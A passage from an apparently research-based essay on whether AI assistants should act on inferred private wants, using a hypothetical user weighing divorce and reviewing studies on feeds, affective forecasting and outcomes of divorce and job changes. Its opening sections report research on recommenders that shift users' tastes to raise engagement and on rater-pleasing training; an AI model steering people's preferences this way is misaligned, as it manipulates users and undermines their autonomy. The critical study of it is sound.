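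So far the system has misread wants that stayed fixed, but wants can also change, sometimes because of the system itself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever the feed makes rewarding. Some tastes also make these users more predictable and so easier to serve. One recommender picked items to please users at each step, while another learned by trial and error to maximise engagement over the whole sequence.

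The long-run recommender moved users' tastes away from their starting point and into one narrow region. Judged by users' tastes at each moment, its choices scored 7.49, against 5.71 for the step-by-step recommender. Judged by users' original tastes, the long-run recommender scored −0.08 and the step-by-step one scored 1.99. Users had become content with things they would originally have had no use for. When the researchers penalised the long-run recommender for moving tastes, its score on current tastes fell to 5.28, but its score on original tastes rose to 6.21.

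*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But seeing it turns him into someone who enjoys them, so the system gains 100 points for each one after that. After three showings, it is 100 points ahead. Because the score counts each reaction as it comes, the system can gain by converting Bob without planning to.

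Changing the score doesn't easily solve the problem, because someone has to decide which Bob should judge. The 2024 paper compares eight answers and finds fault with all of them. If the original Bob judges, the system may hold him to views he would have outgrown. If the final Bob judges, the system can influence him in any way that leaves him pleased. The most cautious answer allows only influence that every possible Bob would accept, which often means doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles letting the final Bob judge. The rater scores a reply after reading it, so the reply can score well by changing the rater's mind.

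In Ana's case, the shift could happen without anyone intending it. She asks about rents for her sister. The assistant infers that Ana may want to separate and begins to include articles about life after divorce in her morning summary. It has plenty of material to choose from. ABC News' *'Divorce-tok' fills social media as creators find audiences by sharing heartbreak* reports millions of posts under the hashtag #divorce on both TikTok and Instagram. Ana reads a few of the articles because they are vivid, so the assistant shows her more. After some weeks, she starts to see her own quarrels in them. Eventually she does want to leave, and she says so.

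In the earlier illustration, the assistant flagged 120,000 users in a million, of whom 24,000 were weighing separation. Suppose it shows all the flagged users material about separation, and one in twenty of the other 96,000 starts considering it as a result. That adds 4,800 people and raises the share of flagged users weighing separation from 20% to 24%. The inference now looks more accurate, and the company might take this as a success, although the assistant has learned nothing new about anyone. To find the error, the company would have to pick some flagged users at random, show them none of the material, and see how many came to consider separation anyway.

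### What experiments on real users found

The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and Carroll and colleagues did not study real users in either of their two papers. In the 2022 simulation, they deliberately chose conditions that would reward manipulation. Experiments with real people have found much smaller effects.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on their party identification, their feelings about the other side, or their well-being. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions. One reason seems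 to be that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm after it is switched off. If the same held for Ana, an assistant that stopped sending her articles about divorce might not undo their effect on her.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. The rankings were meant to improve political debate, for example by promoting posts that appeal to both parties. Together they reduced hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations and had no effect on well-being. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes.

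All of this evidence concerns politics. Loyalty to a spouse may be more like loyalty to a party, which hardly changed, than like an opinion about the news. But someone who is already wavering may be easier to sway than the average participant. The closest evidence on relationships is anecdotal. Wolfe's *The breakup loop and why the TikTok algorithm may keep you heartbroken* describes a 27-year-old accountant whose feed filled with break-up videos days after she left her boyfriend. She welcomed them at first, but after several weeks she wanted to move on. The videos kept coming back despite several attempts to block them, and she felt they were keeping her sad. Others told Wolfe that such videos had helped them. All of these people had already separated, so their stories don't show that a feed can cause a separation.

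### Target's pregnancy predictions

People often cite the American retailer Target as proof that a company can know about a pregnancy before the shopper's family does, and part of the story is well documented. Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, spoke about the company's work at a conference in 2010, and Charles Duhigg described his pregnancy model in *The New York Times Magazine* in February 2012. According to an extract from the article on Farnam Street, Target used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score. If a shopper suddenly started buying large amounts of scent-free soap, for instance, that suggested a birth was near. Pole could also estimate the due date closely enough for Target to time its coupons.

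The same article's famous anecdote is about an unnamed man who goes to a Target near Minneapolis to complain that the shop has sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby things, and later learns that she is pregnant. *Forbes* then ran a headline saying that Target had worked this out before her father did. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, traces the story from the talk to the headline and shows how unsubstantiated assumptions gained acceptance on the way. AI Incident Database's *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020) rejects the headline's claim. Even if the man did complain, the anecdote doesn't show how many households with nobody pregnant received the same coupons, so it can't show that the model was accurate.

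The comparison with Ana is also weaker than it looks, because material about leaving a husband may help create the wish to leave, whereas coupons can't cause a pregnancy. A pregnancy also becomes obvious within months, while a wish to leave has no set time by which it becomes clear.

An accurate inference can still lead to a cruel result. Kathryn Wheeler, whose account appears on Patient Safety Learning, recalls that her feeds reflected her pregnancy before her family or doctor knew. When she was 22 weeks pregnant, TikTok showed her a woman holding a baby who had been stillborn at 23 weeks.

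### What an assistant can do that a feed cannot

A feed can offer Ana a "not interested" button but can't ask her why she watched something, as an assistant can. There is some evidence that asking helps. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people described their ideal feed in writing, and a language model then interviewed some of them about its purpose, its topics and the kinds of post they would or wouldn't want. In the interviewed group, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% preferred the one built from their own description, and the rest had no preference. People who received similar written guidance instead of an interview showed no clear improvement. The interview helped most when the first description had left out what was particular to the person.

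So people have wants they don't put into words until someone asks. Other studies of feeds support this, with some qualifications. In *Bonsai* (2025), participants described the feed they wanted in plain language. Some found their interests hard to express, while others felt perfectly in control of their ordinary feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants configured feeds around their own values, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) readily distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first.

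The interview method doesn't fit Ana's case as well, though. The interviewer worked partly by suggesting directions and giving examples, which is harmless when the question is how much sarcasm someone likes in a humour feed. But if the assistant gives separation as an example of what Ana might be thinking about, it raises the decision before she has. An open question avoids this but gives her less help putting into words something she has not yet admitted to herself.

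An assistant can also give its reasons, which lets Ana correct a wrong guess. But those reasons can also persuade her, especially when they come from a program that has been right about her taxes for eight months. Ana can dismiss a video about a stranger's divorce more easily than a remark about her own marriage. Researchers have begun to measure how much people act on such remarks in trials of chatbot advice.

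Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that a feed can fail people even if the company running it isn't greedy. But companies do have commercial incentives, and an assistant's maker may have several at once. If it earns more when people talk to the assistant for longer, it gains from a user who comes back every night to go over the same quarrel, whether or not she ever leaves. If it takes a commission on what its agents buy or book, it gains when she moves, because she pays for a deposit, a van and new furniture. A flat monthly subscription weakens both incentives, although the company still wants subscribers to feel that they can't do without the product.

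These incentives don't always work against the user. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested slightly increased the time people spent on X while reducing hostility. A company might also keep its assistant away from the subject of divorce for fear of headlines like those about Bing. That would protect Ana from a bad guess but leave her without help if she wanted it. She can't tell whether the assistant is silent out of respect for her or to protect the company.

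## How well people predict their own happiness after a big change

People who are thinking of leaving a marriage or a job usually try to imagine how they would feel afterwards, which psychologists call affective forecasting. If Ana could do this well, her forecast would be the best available evidence of whether she would be better off divorced. According to Coleman's *Affective forecasting* (2022), people are good at predicting whether an event will feel pleasant or unpleasant, but they often misjudge how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Ana knows that a divorce would hurt, but she can't easily tell whether it would still hurt two years later.

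### Break-ups and lost elections

The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strong a future feeling will be or how long it will last. In a well-known demonstration, *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked 532 students in Texas to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had never been through a break-up also predicted how happy they would be two months after one.

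| Students | Average happiness |
|---|---|
| Never had a break-up, today | 5.27 |
| The same students' forecast for two months after a break-up | 3.89 |
| Had a break-up within the past two months | 5.42 |
| Had a break-up longer ago | 5.46 |

The forecast was about a point and a half too low. Single students were more accurate in predicting how they would feel after a positive change. They expected to score 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships scored 5.71 to 5.91.

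Gilbert and colleagues discuss a weakness in this comparison, which is that the forecasts and the outcomes came from different people. Students who had never had a break-up may have been the ones who would take it worst. They may also have imagined being left, while some of the others had done the leaving, as Ana would. So the researchers turned to an event that nobody in the study could control. They questioned voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them again a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate had scored 5.00 on election day and expected to drop to 4.07 if he or she lost. They scored 5.33 after the loss. The sample is tiny, and a candidate's defeat is a much smaller blow to a voter than losing a husband.

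The researchers' explanation is that people have a "psychological immune system", habits such as rationalising and finding fault with what they have lost, but overlook it when they predict how they will feel. They call this oversight immune neglect. The losing voters seem to have started rationalising the result within a month. Their rating of the winner, George W. Bush, rose from 2.93 to 3.60 before he took office, although they had predicted that it would not change.

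Laboratory experiments tested the idea more directly. In one, students were told that either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians had judged them to have the worst of three personality types. A program's judgment is easier to dismiss, so the students who received it should feel better sooner. Across these experiments, people who only imagined the bad news expected to feel equally bad whether or not it was easy to dismiss.

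### California

Immune neglect applies only to bad events, but another error affects both good and bad ones and bears directly on Ana's search for flats in another city. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. Each student used a scale from −5 to +5 to rate either their own life or the life of a similar student at one of the other universities.

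Students in the Midwest and California were equally satisfied with their own lives, with a difference of 0.01 points. But both groups expected other Californians to be happier than other Midwesterners, by 0.57 points among Midwesterners and 0.64 among Californians. They were right that Californians liked their weather more. Californians' satisfaction with their winters was four points higher, but this hardly affected how they judged their lives as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call this the focusing illusion, in which people give too much weight to whatever they are attending to. People comparing two places think about how they differ rather than about the work, friends and money that residents mostly think about.

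The study compared residents and did not follow anyone through a move, so it can't show that moving leaves people no happier. But it suggests that a list of flats is a poor basis for predicting happiness. The list shows Ana the rent and the balcony but not whether she would have anyone to eat with. Coleman describes an experiment with students about to be randomly assigned to dormitories. They based their forecasts on the buildings, which varied a lot, and neglected social life, which varied less but which they rated as more important.

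The order of questions can have a similar effect. In an experiment that Schkade and Kahneman cite, students said how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, with a correlation of 0.12, but the correlation was 0.66 when the question about dates came first. If an assistant has just helped Ana apologise to her husband and then asks how her life is going, her answer may well reflect the quarrel more than the rest of her life.

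### The dispute over how to ask

Some psychologists think the standard experiments exaggerate how badly people predict their own happiness. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later, they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that people misunderstand the first question because they have just pictured the event, and so predict how they will feel when thinking about it.

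Researchers asked 394 students before the 2008 US presidential election how they would feel if Barack Obama won. Students gave practically the same forecast whether the question was about their happiness in general or their happiness about the result. After the election, John McCain's supporters were much happier in general than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. But the McCain supporters who reported how happy they were about Obama's victory had predicted that feeling almost exactly. In a second study, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

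A third study showed that clearer questions help people predict their mood. Students predicted their mood after an exam grade that was lower than they expected. One group first said how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. This group then predicted a general happiness of 5.14 out of 9, while students who went straight to the general question predicted 4.33.

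Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. The table gives the average overestimate in standard deviations.

| What researchers asked after the event | Immediately | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How people felt in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How people felt about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified or miscoded others, and combined conditions designed to have opposite effects. Their recalculation raised the estimate of −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies, and the estimate of 0.37 to 0.53. Levine, Lench and colleagues defended their coding in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) and pointed out that the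 general question after a delay still produced the largest error in both sets of calculations.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their happiness in general, but they disagree about whether people also misjudge how they will feel when they are thinking about the event. A study of break-ups by Eastwick and colleagues (2008) counts against the more optimistic view. The researchers measured predicted and actual distress at several points, to separate errors about its intensity from errors about how quickly it fades. Levine and colleagues listed the study among those in which people overestimated their feelings about an event, but left it out of their pooled analysis because it combined questions about the event with questions about happiness in general.

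The more recent *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* describes the findings as inconsistent, because people overestimate their feelings in some studies, underestimate them in others and are sometimes accurate. Even people who misjudge how strongly they will feel may have some ability to predict whether they will feel better or worse than others, though not very well. A meta-analysis that Levine and colleagues cite found an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and actual feelings.

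For Ana, both kinds of feeling matter. She might be content on most days after a divorce and still be miserable whenever she thinks about it. If she asks an assistant for help deciding, "How would you feel if you left?" is a poor question because it doesn't distinguish between the two. It would be better to ask how she would feel about having left, and then what an ordinary day would be like.

### Forecasts from German households

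A large German survey avoids the problem of wording because its questions about happiness don't mention any event. Each year from 1991 to 2004, interviewers asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10, and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) took each person's forecast from the first interview after a major event and compared it with their actual satisfaction five years later. They measured both relative to the same person's satisfaction in earlier years, so that habitual pessimists would not distort the result.

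Widowed people made the largest error, underestimating their satisfaction five years later by 0.63 points on average. People who had lost a job or become disabled were also too pessimistic, while newly married people were too optimistic.

Odermatt and Stutzer express the error as a fraction, α, of the change still to come:

α = (forecast − later satisfaction) / (current satisfaction − later satisfaction).

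α is 0 for a person who foresees the change perfectly and 1 for a person who expects to stay exactly as they are now. In the first year, widowed people were 1.24 points below their earlier level, and five years later they were roughly back to it. They failed to foresee about 0.63 points of that recovery, which makes α about 0.63/1.24, or one half. Those who remained widowed made errors of a similar size, so failing to foresee how far they would adapt seems to be at least part of the explanation, even if some also underestimated their chances of finding a new partner.

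For separation and divorce, the researchers found no consistent error in either direction, and the estimates depended on which sample they used. On average, people expected their lives to improve after a separation, and to some extent they did. Individuals could still have forecast badly, because the average error would be zero if half of them were two points too hopeful and the other half two points too gloomy.

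These people had also already separated when they made their forecasts, so they knew who had kept the flat and how the children were taking it. Ana would have to forecast while still married, with much less information, and the German data don't show how well people do that.

### Exaggerated pain and exaggerated relief

Gilbert and colleagues found a much stronger bias in people's predictions about bad events than about good ones. This lends some support to the idea that people like Ana may stay too long because they are too afraid of leaving. An assistant that accepted this explanation might expect Ana to cope better than she thinks, and encourage her to go.

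The reasoning fails because people adapt to staying as well. The losing voters came to like a governor they couldn't replace. Ana's decision depends on how happy she would be if she left compared with if she stayed, and the break-up study measured errors only in predictions about leaving. Suppose she expects her happiness, on the same scale from 1 to 7, to be 4 if she leaves and 5 if she stays.

| | Leave | Stay |
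|---|---|---|
| Ana's forecast | 4 | 5 |
| Outcome if she is 1.5 too pessimistic about leaving only | 5.5 | 5 |
| Outcome if she is 1.5 too pessimistic about both | 5.5 | 6.5 |

In the second row she should leave, and in the third she should stay, as her own forecast implied. An assistant that knew the average error about break-ups, but not her error about the marriage, could not tell which row applied to her.

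People also overestimate the relief of escaping a bad situation. Coleman cites a study in which kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, but it rose by 15. In another study, dialysis patients rated their mood at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to +2, close to healthy people's rating of 0.8. The patients thought their mood would be 1.2 if they were healthy, and the healthy people thought theirs would be −0.4 if they were patients. If marriage works in a similar way, an unhappy wife may overestimate how happy she would be if she were single, and her contented friends may overestimate how unhappy divorced people are.

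How well people adapt also depends on what they are adapting to. Coleman suggests that people get used to many disabilities because these don't demand constant attention, but find it hard to get used to depression because it is so often on their minds. By the same logic, Ana might adapt to a small flat fairly easily but never get used to a husband who belittles her every evening. She might also misjudge both futures because of how she feels now. People tend to assume that their future tastes will resemble their present ones, an error psychologists call projection bias. After months of sleeping five hours a night, Ana may find it hard to imagine enjoying anyone's company.

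### Learning from people who have been through it

Ana could ask someone who has already been through the change instead of trying to imagine it. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested this idea in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). Students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how much another student had enjoyed a date with the same person than when they had information about that person. They still believed the information about the person would be the better guide.

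Another person's report can help because it reflects what people tend to leave out when they imagine a change. Schkade and Kahneman found a similar pattern when they asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known anyone with the condition guessed that bad moods outnumbered good ones, 43% to 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed that good moods outnumbered bad ones, 53% to 20%.

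The speed-dating result probably doesn't carry over to divorce. Both students met the same person under the same conditions, whereas two divorces may have little in common. One woman might leave a violent man and keep the house, while another leaves a dull man and loses most of her friends. Ana could look for someone in a similar position, but she would have to know which similarities matter.

Memory can also distort a friend's account. The student had just come from the date, while a divorced friend may be describing a marriage that ended years ago. After their operations, the transplant patients in Coleman's overview remembered their earlier quality of life as much worse than they had rated it at the time. If divorced people do the same with their marriages, their accounts will make leaving look better than it was. Even a friend who remembers her marriage accurately can't know how she would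 have felt if she had stayed.

An assistant has been trained on far more accounts of divorce than any friend could read. But people who write about their divorces online aren't a random sample, and they write with the divorce at the centre of their attention. A model trained on their accounts could easily reproduce the focusing illusion, overestimating how much divorce affects happiness. Surveys that follow thousands of people through separation would be a better source, though they also need careful reading.

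### Language models as forecasters of well-being

The evidence that people predict their own happiness badly does not show that an assistant would do better. Researchers have begun to test how well language models estimate people's well-being, but these tests cover only the present. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) used survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four models estimated each person's life satisfaction from a short profile, which covered matters such as age, education, work, health and how much freedom the person felt they had. The estimates were not equally accurate everywhere.

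*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models largely reproduced the differences between social groups, but their estimates were bunched much more closely together than people's real answers. Some bunching is reasonable, because two people with the same profile may score 3 and 9, and the best single guess for both is somewhere in between. But it makes the estimates least accurate for people who are unusually miserable or unusually content, and the miserable are the people who matter when an assistant is considering whether to mention divorce. At least three of the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the strongest current systems might do better.

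A model can have the same weakness despite high overall accuracy. In *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025), medical language models classified people in a Danish survey of 19,000 with 94% accuracy, but scored only 73% on macro F1, which gives a rare group as much weight as a common one. If most Danes are satisfied, a model can be accurate overall while misclassifying many of those who are not.

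These models also had an easier task than Ana's assistant would. They used people's own questionnaire answers to estimate how satisfied those people already were. The assistant would have to predict how Ana's satisfaction would change both if she left and if she stayed. Even with full questionnaires from both partners, Joel and colleagues could explain very little of how couples' satisfaction changed.

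A fair test would begin before anyone decided. Researchers would ask people who were considering a separation to predict how satisfied they would be in two and five years, both if they left and if they stayed. A model would make the same predictions from their chat histories, and the researchers would then follow everyone, whatever they chose. This would check only the forecast for the path each person took. To compare the two paths, the researchers would need people who were alike at the start but chose differently, and such people are rarely alike in everything that matters.

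The assistant could correct Ana's forecast using the average error in past studies, but the correction depends on which study it uses. The study of students' break-ups suggests adding a point and a half to her forecast for life after leaving, while the German data on divorce suggest no consistent correction.

It may be more useful to help Ana forecast for herself. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment in which students predicted how they would feel in the days after their college team won or lost an important match. Those who first wrote out how they would spend those days, including classes, meals and seeing friends, overestimated the effect less. An assistant could help Ana write out an ordinary week in the new flat and one at home, without predicting which would make her happier. But if she had not brought up leaving, the exercise would fix her attention on it.

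## What happens to people who divorce, quit or move

Ana could also look at what happened to other people who left a marriage, a job or a city, but comparing them with people who stayed can badly mislead her. In *Do Divorcing Couples Become Happier By Breaking Up?*, Gardner and Oswald (2005) found that married people in Britain scored about 1.3 points better than divorced and separated people on a 36-point measure of mental strain, a gap about two-thirds the size of the effect of unemployment. This doesn't show that divorce caused the gap, because unhappy people may be more likely to divorce. In *Time does not heal all wounds*, Lucas (2005) found that Germans who later divorced were less satisfied, even before marrying, than those who stayed married.

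The comparison can also overstate how much those who stayed would gain by leaving. People tend to leave when they expect to gain from it, so those who left may have had more to gain than those who stayed. Researchers have tried to avoid this bias by studying cases where chance influenced who made the change, or by following the same people before and after it.

### The coin-toss study

In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) describes a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. They picked a question such as "Should I quit my job", rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. They could also name a friend or relative who would later answer questions about them. Heads usually meant change. The site encouraged people who got heads to act within two months, and told those who got tails to leave things as they were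 for at least that long. Levitt surveyed everyone again after two months and six months.

The site opened in January 2013 and produced 22,511 usable coin tosses in about a year. About 8,000 were for decisions that independent raters considered important. Levitt recruited mainly through media connected with his *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, and his participants tended to be young, male and highly educated.

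On the important decisions, 56% of people did what the coin told them. Half would have done so by luck, so the coin's real influence was modest: heads made a change about 11 percentage points likelier than tails did. But because the toss was random, the people who got heads and the people who got tails were alike to begin with. Levitt could therefore compare the two groups, whatever their members went on to do, and attribute the difference in happiness to the extra changes in the heads group:

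gain from changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

After six months, the estimated gain in happiness from important decisions was 2.15 points. Levitt describes the scale as seven-point in one place and ten-point in another, but the averages are around 7, which fits a ten-point scale. The estimate is a ratio with a denominator of 0.112, so the numerator must have been only about 0.24 points. After two months, the estimated gain was 0.55 points and could easily have been zero. Decisions that the raters thought less important, such as whether to dye one's hair, showed no gain in happiness at either time.

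The table shows the results for six of the important decisions after six months. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Levitt's standard errors.

| Decision | Tosses | Estimated gain in happiness | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit a job | 2,186 | 5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Break up | 1,686 | 2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Go back to school | 1,203 | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Start a business | 893 | 5.3 | −5.9 to 16.4 |
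| Move | 762 | 3.2 | −2.3 to 8.6 |
| Have a child | 415 | −0.5 | −3.0 to 2.1 |

Only the ranges for quitting and breaking up exclude zero, and even those are very wide. A gain of 5.2 points is hard to take literally when the average participant scored about 7 out of 10. The estimate for moving is nearly useless because the coin had no effect on whether people had moved after two months and only a small, uncertain effect after six.

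The method also magnifies small errors, because dividing by 0.112 multiplies the difference in happiness by about nine. Levitt has to assume that the coin affected people's happiness only through what they did. If the coin itself had made them 0.1 points happier or sadder, the estimate would be wrong by almost a full point.

Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received only 8,159 completed surveys at six months, partly because he ended the study before 3,655 people were due to get their second survey. He used the friends and relatives to check who was missing. On important decisions, people who had followed the coin were somewhat likelier to reply at six months (75% against 68%), so the coin probably influenced behaviour less than it seems. He found no clear sign that happy people had replied after heads and unhappy people after tails, which would have been a more serious problem for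 the happiness result.

Participants and their friends reported about the same difference in happiness between people who had made a change and people who had not, so self-report seems to be a smaller problem than one might fear. Still, someone who has convinced herself that she was right to leave may well have convinced her friends too. Too few friends replied for Levitt to repeat the coin-based calculation with their ratings.

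*Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (Oxford University Press, 2020) gives Levitt's rule of thumb as choosing change "whenever you cannot decide what you should do". It is easy to overlook that this rule is only for people who are undecided. His participants came to the website with a question already in mind, and on average they put their chance of making the change at 42%. For important decisions, the estimate applies only to the roughly one person in nine whose choice depended on the coin. Levitt writes that it would be no surprise if divorce devastated a married person who was not close to leaving.

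The study would be relevant to Ana if she told her assistant that she had gone back and forth about her marriage for months. She has said nothing like that, and in the earlier illustration there was only a 20% chance that she was considering separation at all. An assistant that applied Levitt's rule to her would be mistaking its own uncertainty about her for indecision on her part.

### Before and after a divorce

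The main evidence on marriages that have lasted some years comes from surveys that question the same people every year. Gardner and Oswald used a British survey of this kind to follow about 430 people whose marriages ended in divorce or separation between 1992 and 2001. Each year, these people answered twelve questions on topics such as lost sleep, worry and confidence. The answers add up to a score from 0 to 36. Higher scores mean more strain, and healthy people typically score 10 to 13.

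| Average strain | Two years before | One year before | Year of the event | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorced or separated | 12.98 | 14.25 | 14.85 | 12.42 | 11.98 |
| Widowed | 11.69 | 12.27 | 17.20 | 13.07 | 11.77 |
| Stayed married | 10.92 | 10.96 | 11.00 | 11.06 | 11.09 |

Strain rose as the breakup approached, then fell below its starting level. Over the whole period, people who split up improved by about one point relative to people who stayed married. Gardner and Oswald conclude that "divorce works" for the couples who go through with it, but not that more couples should divorce, since the ones who did were already under unusual strain.

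Lucas reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the German survey data, which covered 18 years and included 817 people who divorced. Their life satisfaction fell as the divorce approached and gradually rose afterwards, but did not fully recover.

The two results are less contradictory than they look because they use different baselines. Lucas's baseline was the part of the marriage at least three years before the divorce, according to HealthDay's *Emotional Pain of Divorce Lingers Long After Split*. Gardner and Oswald started two years before the divorce, when the couples were already two points more strained than those who stayed together. If a marriage worsens over several years, people can be better off after divorcing than they were shortly before it, but still worse off than they were earlier in the marriage. The studies also used different measures in different countries, so the baselines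 may not fully explain the difference.

Ana needs to know how she would feel in two years if she stayed, and neither baseline quite measures that. The good years may be over whether or not she divorces, in which case Lucas's comparison makes leaving look worse than it is. But couples often split up when things are at their worst, and some bad periods pass, so part of the recovery that Gardner and Oswald saw might have happened without a divorce.

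Their data also cover both partners in 147 couples. Two years before the break, the wives were 1.26 points more strained than their husbands. In the year of the break, the husbands were 0.67 points more strained than their wives, and two years later the usual gap had returned. Ana's assistant would hear how that year went for her but not for her husband.

### When the law made it easier to leave

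Changes in divorce law provide a different kind of evidence because they affect people who stay married as well as people who leave. Most American states now allow unilateral divorce, in which one spouse can end the marriage without the other's consent, and many introduced it in the early 1970s. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) estimated the effects of 37 such reforms using their different dates, with 14 states that made no change in the period as a comparison.

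Suicide among women fell by 8–10% on average over the twenty years after a state reformed its divorce laws. The decline was near zero for the first six years and reached 16–19% after nineteen. It was concentrated among women aged 25 to 65, and the rate had not been falling before the reforms, which suggests that the laws were responsible. Stevenson and Wolfers found no clear effect on men, though they couldn't rule out a moderate one. When they allowed for a separate long-term trend in each state, the estimates for women shrank slightly and were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

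Domestic violence fell by about a third. Between surveys in 1976 and 1985, the share of couples in which the husband had been violent fell by 1.7 percentage points in the states that reformed their divorce laws and rose by 2.5 points in the others. This evidence is weaker, because 31 states had already changed their laws by the first survey and both surveys covered only couples who were still living together. The number of women killed by their partners also fell, by about 10%, but that decline may have begun before the reforms.

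The reforms caused only a small and temporary rise in divorces, too small to explain the large fall in violence. Stevenson and Wolfers argue that some of the fall came from marriages that continued, because a spouse who could credibly leave could more easily demand better treatment. So the option of leaving may help someone who never uses it. This is relevant to the version of Ana whose husband belittles her, although the surveys measured violence rather than belittling. But the reforms gave spouses a new right, and Ana presumably has that right already. An assistant that mentioned divorce might still tell her about a right she hadn't understood.

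### Children

The largest recent study of children is considerably less encouraging. In *Divorce, Family Arrangements, and Children's Adult Outcomes*, Johnston, Jones and Pope (2025) linked tax and census records for more than 5 million Americans born between 1988 and 1993. They compared siblings to avoid comparing different kinds of family. If the parents divorce when one child is 3 and the other is 13, the younger child spends ten more years of childhood with divorced parents.

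Children who were five or younger when their parents divorced earned 13% less at age 27 than they would have otherwise. Their risk of dying by 25 rose by 0.39 percentage points, or 35%, and their risk of incarceration by 0.20 points, or 43%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Divorce Can Negatively Affect Children, Even Into Adulthood* (2026) gives these increases as 45% and 40%. Divorce had no significant effect on whether the children were married or employed in their mid-twenties. NBER's *Parental Divorce and Children's Long-Term Outcomes* shows that the loss of income was smaller for children who were older when their parents divorced.

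Johnston and colleagues attribute 25–60% of the effects of divorce to lost income, worse neighbourhoods and greater distance from the parent who left. Household income fell by half at the divorce, and families became almost three times as likely to move, often to poorer neighbourhoods.

The researchers could not identify equally unhappy families that stayed together, which is the comparison that matters most to an unhappy parent. The older sibling in their comparison had more years in the family before it broke up, but that sibling's parents still divorced. If Ana has children, the study shows that a divorce may harm them, but not whether they would do better if she stayed with a husband she wanted to leave.

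Older research suggests that much of the harm to children of divorced parents comes from conflict at home. In a meta-analysis of 92 studies, Amato and Keith (1991) found the most consistent support for that explanation. Children of divorced parents typically scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on well-being than children in intact families. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen child of divorced parents would score higher than a randomly chosen one from an intact family about 46% of the time.

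### A new job

People who change jobs usually feel better at first. Boswell, Boudreau and Tichy (2005), in *The relationship between employee job change and job satisfaction*, found that managers were dissatisfied before they chose to leave, became more satisfied immediately after the change, and then grew less satisfied again. They called this the honeymoon-hangover effect. Their sample was several hundred high-level American managers, according to Chadi and Hetschko (2014), so the effect could have been limited to people with unusually good jobs.

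Newer evidence suggests that the pattern is general. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of New Labor Market Entrants' Job Satisfaction Trajectories*, followed people in Britain and Australia from their first jobs onwards. Satisfaction rose with each job change, by more each time, but returned to its earlier level within a year or two.

Changing jobs can still benefit people who end up no more satisfied with their work. In the Australian data, pay, responsibility and the complexity of the work all increased with each change. Satisfaction with life as a whole also rose significantly at two of the job changes in Britain and one in Australia.

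Satisfaction after leaving a job also depends on how people came to leave. LSE's *Changing jobs does not necessarily bring you happiness* reports that, in German data, people who quit had the largest gains in satisfaction and those whose employer closed down had the smallest. People who quit have usually found something they prefer, while a closure also forces out people who were content. An assistant would be too optimistic if it used the average quitter to predict how a contented employee would fare after leaving.

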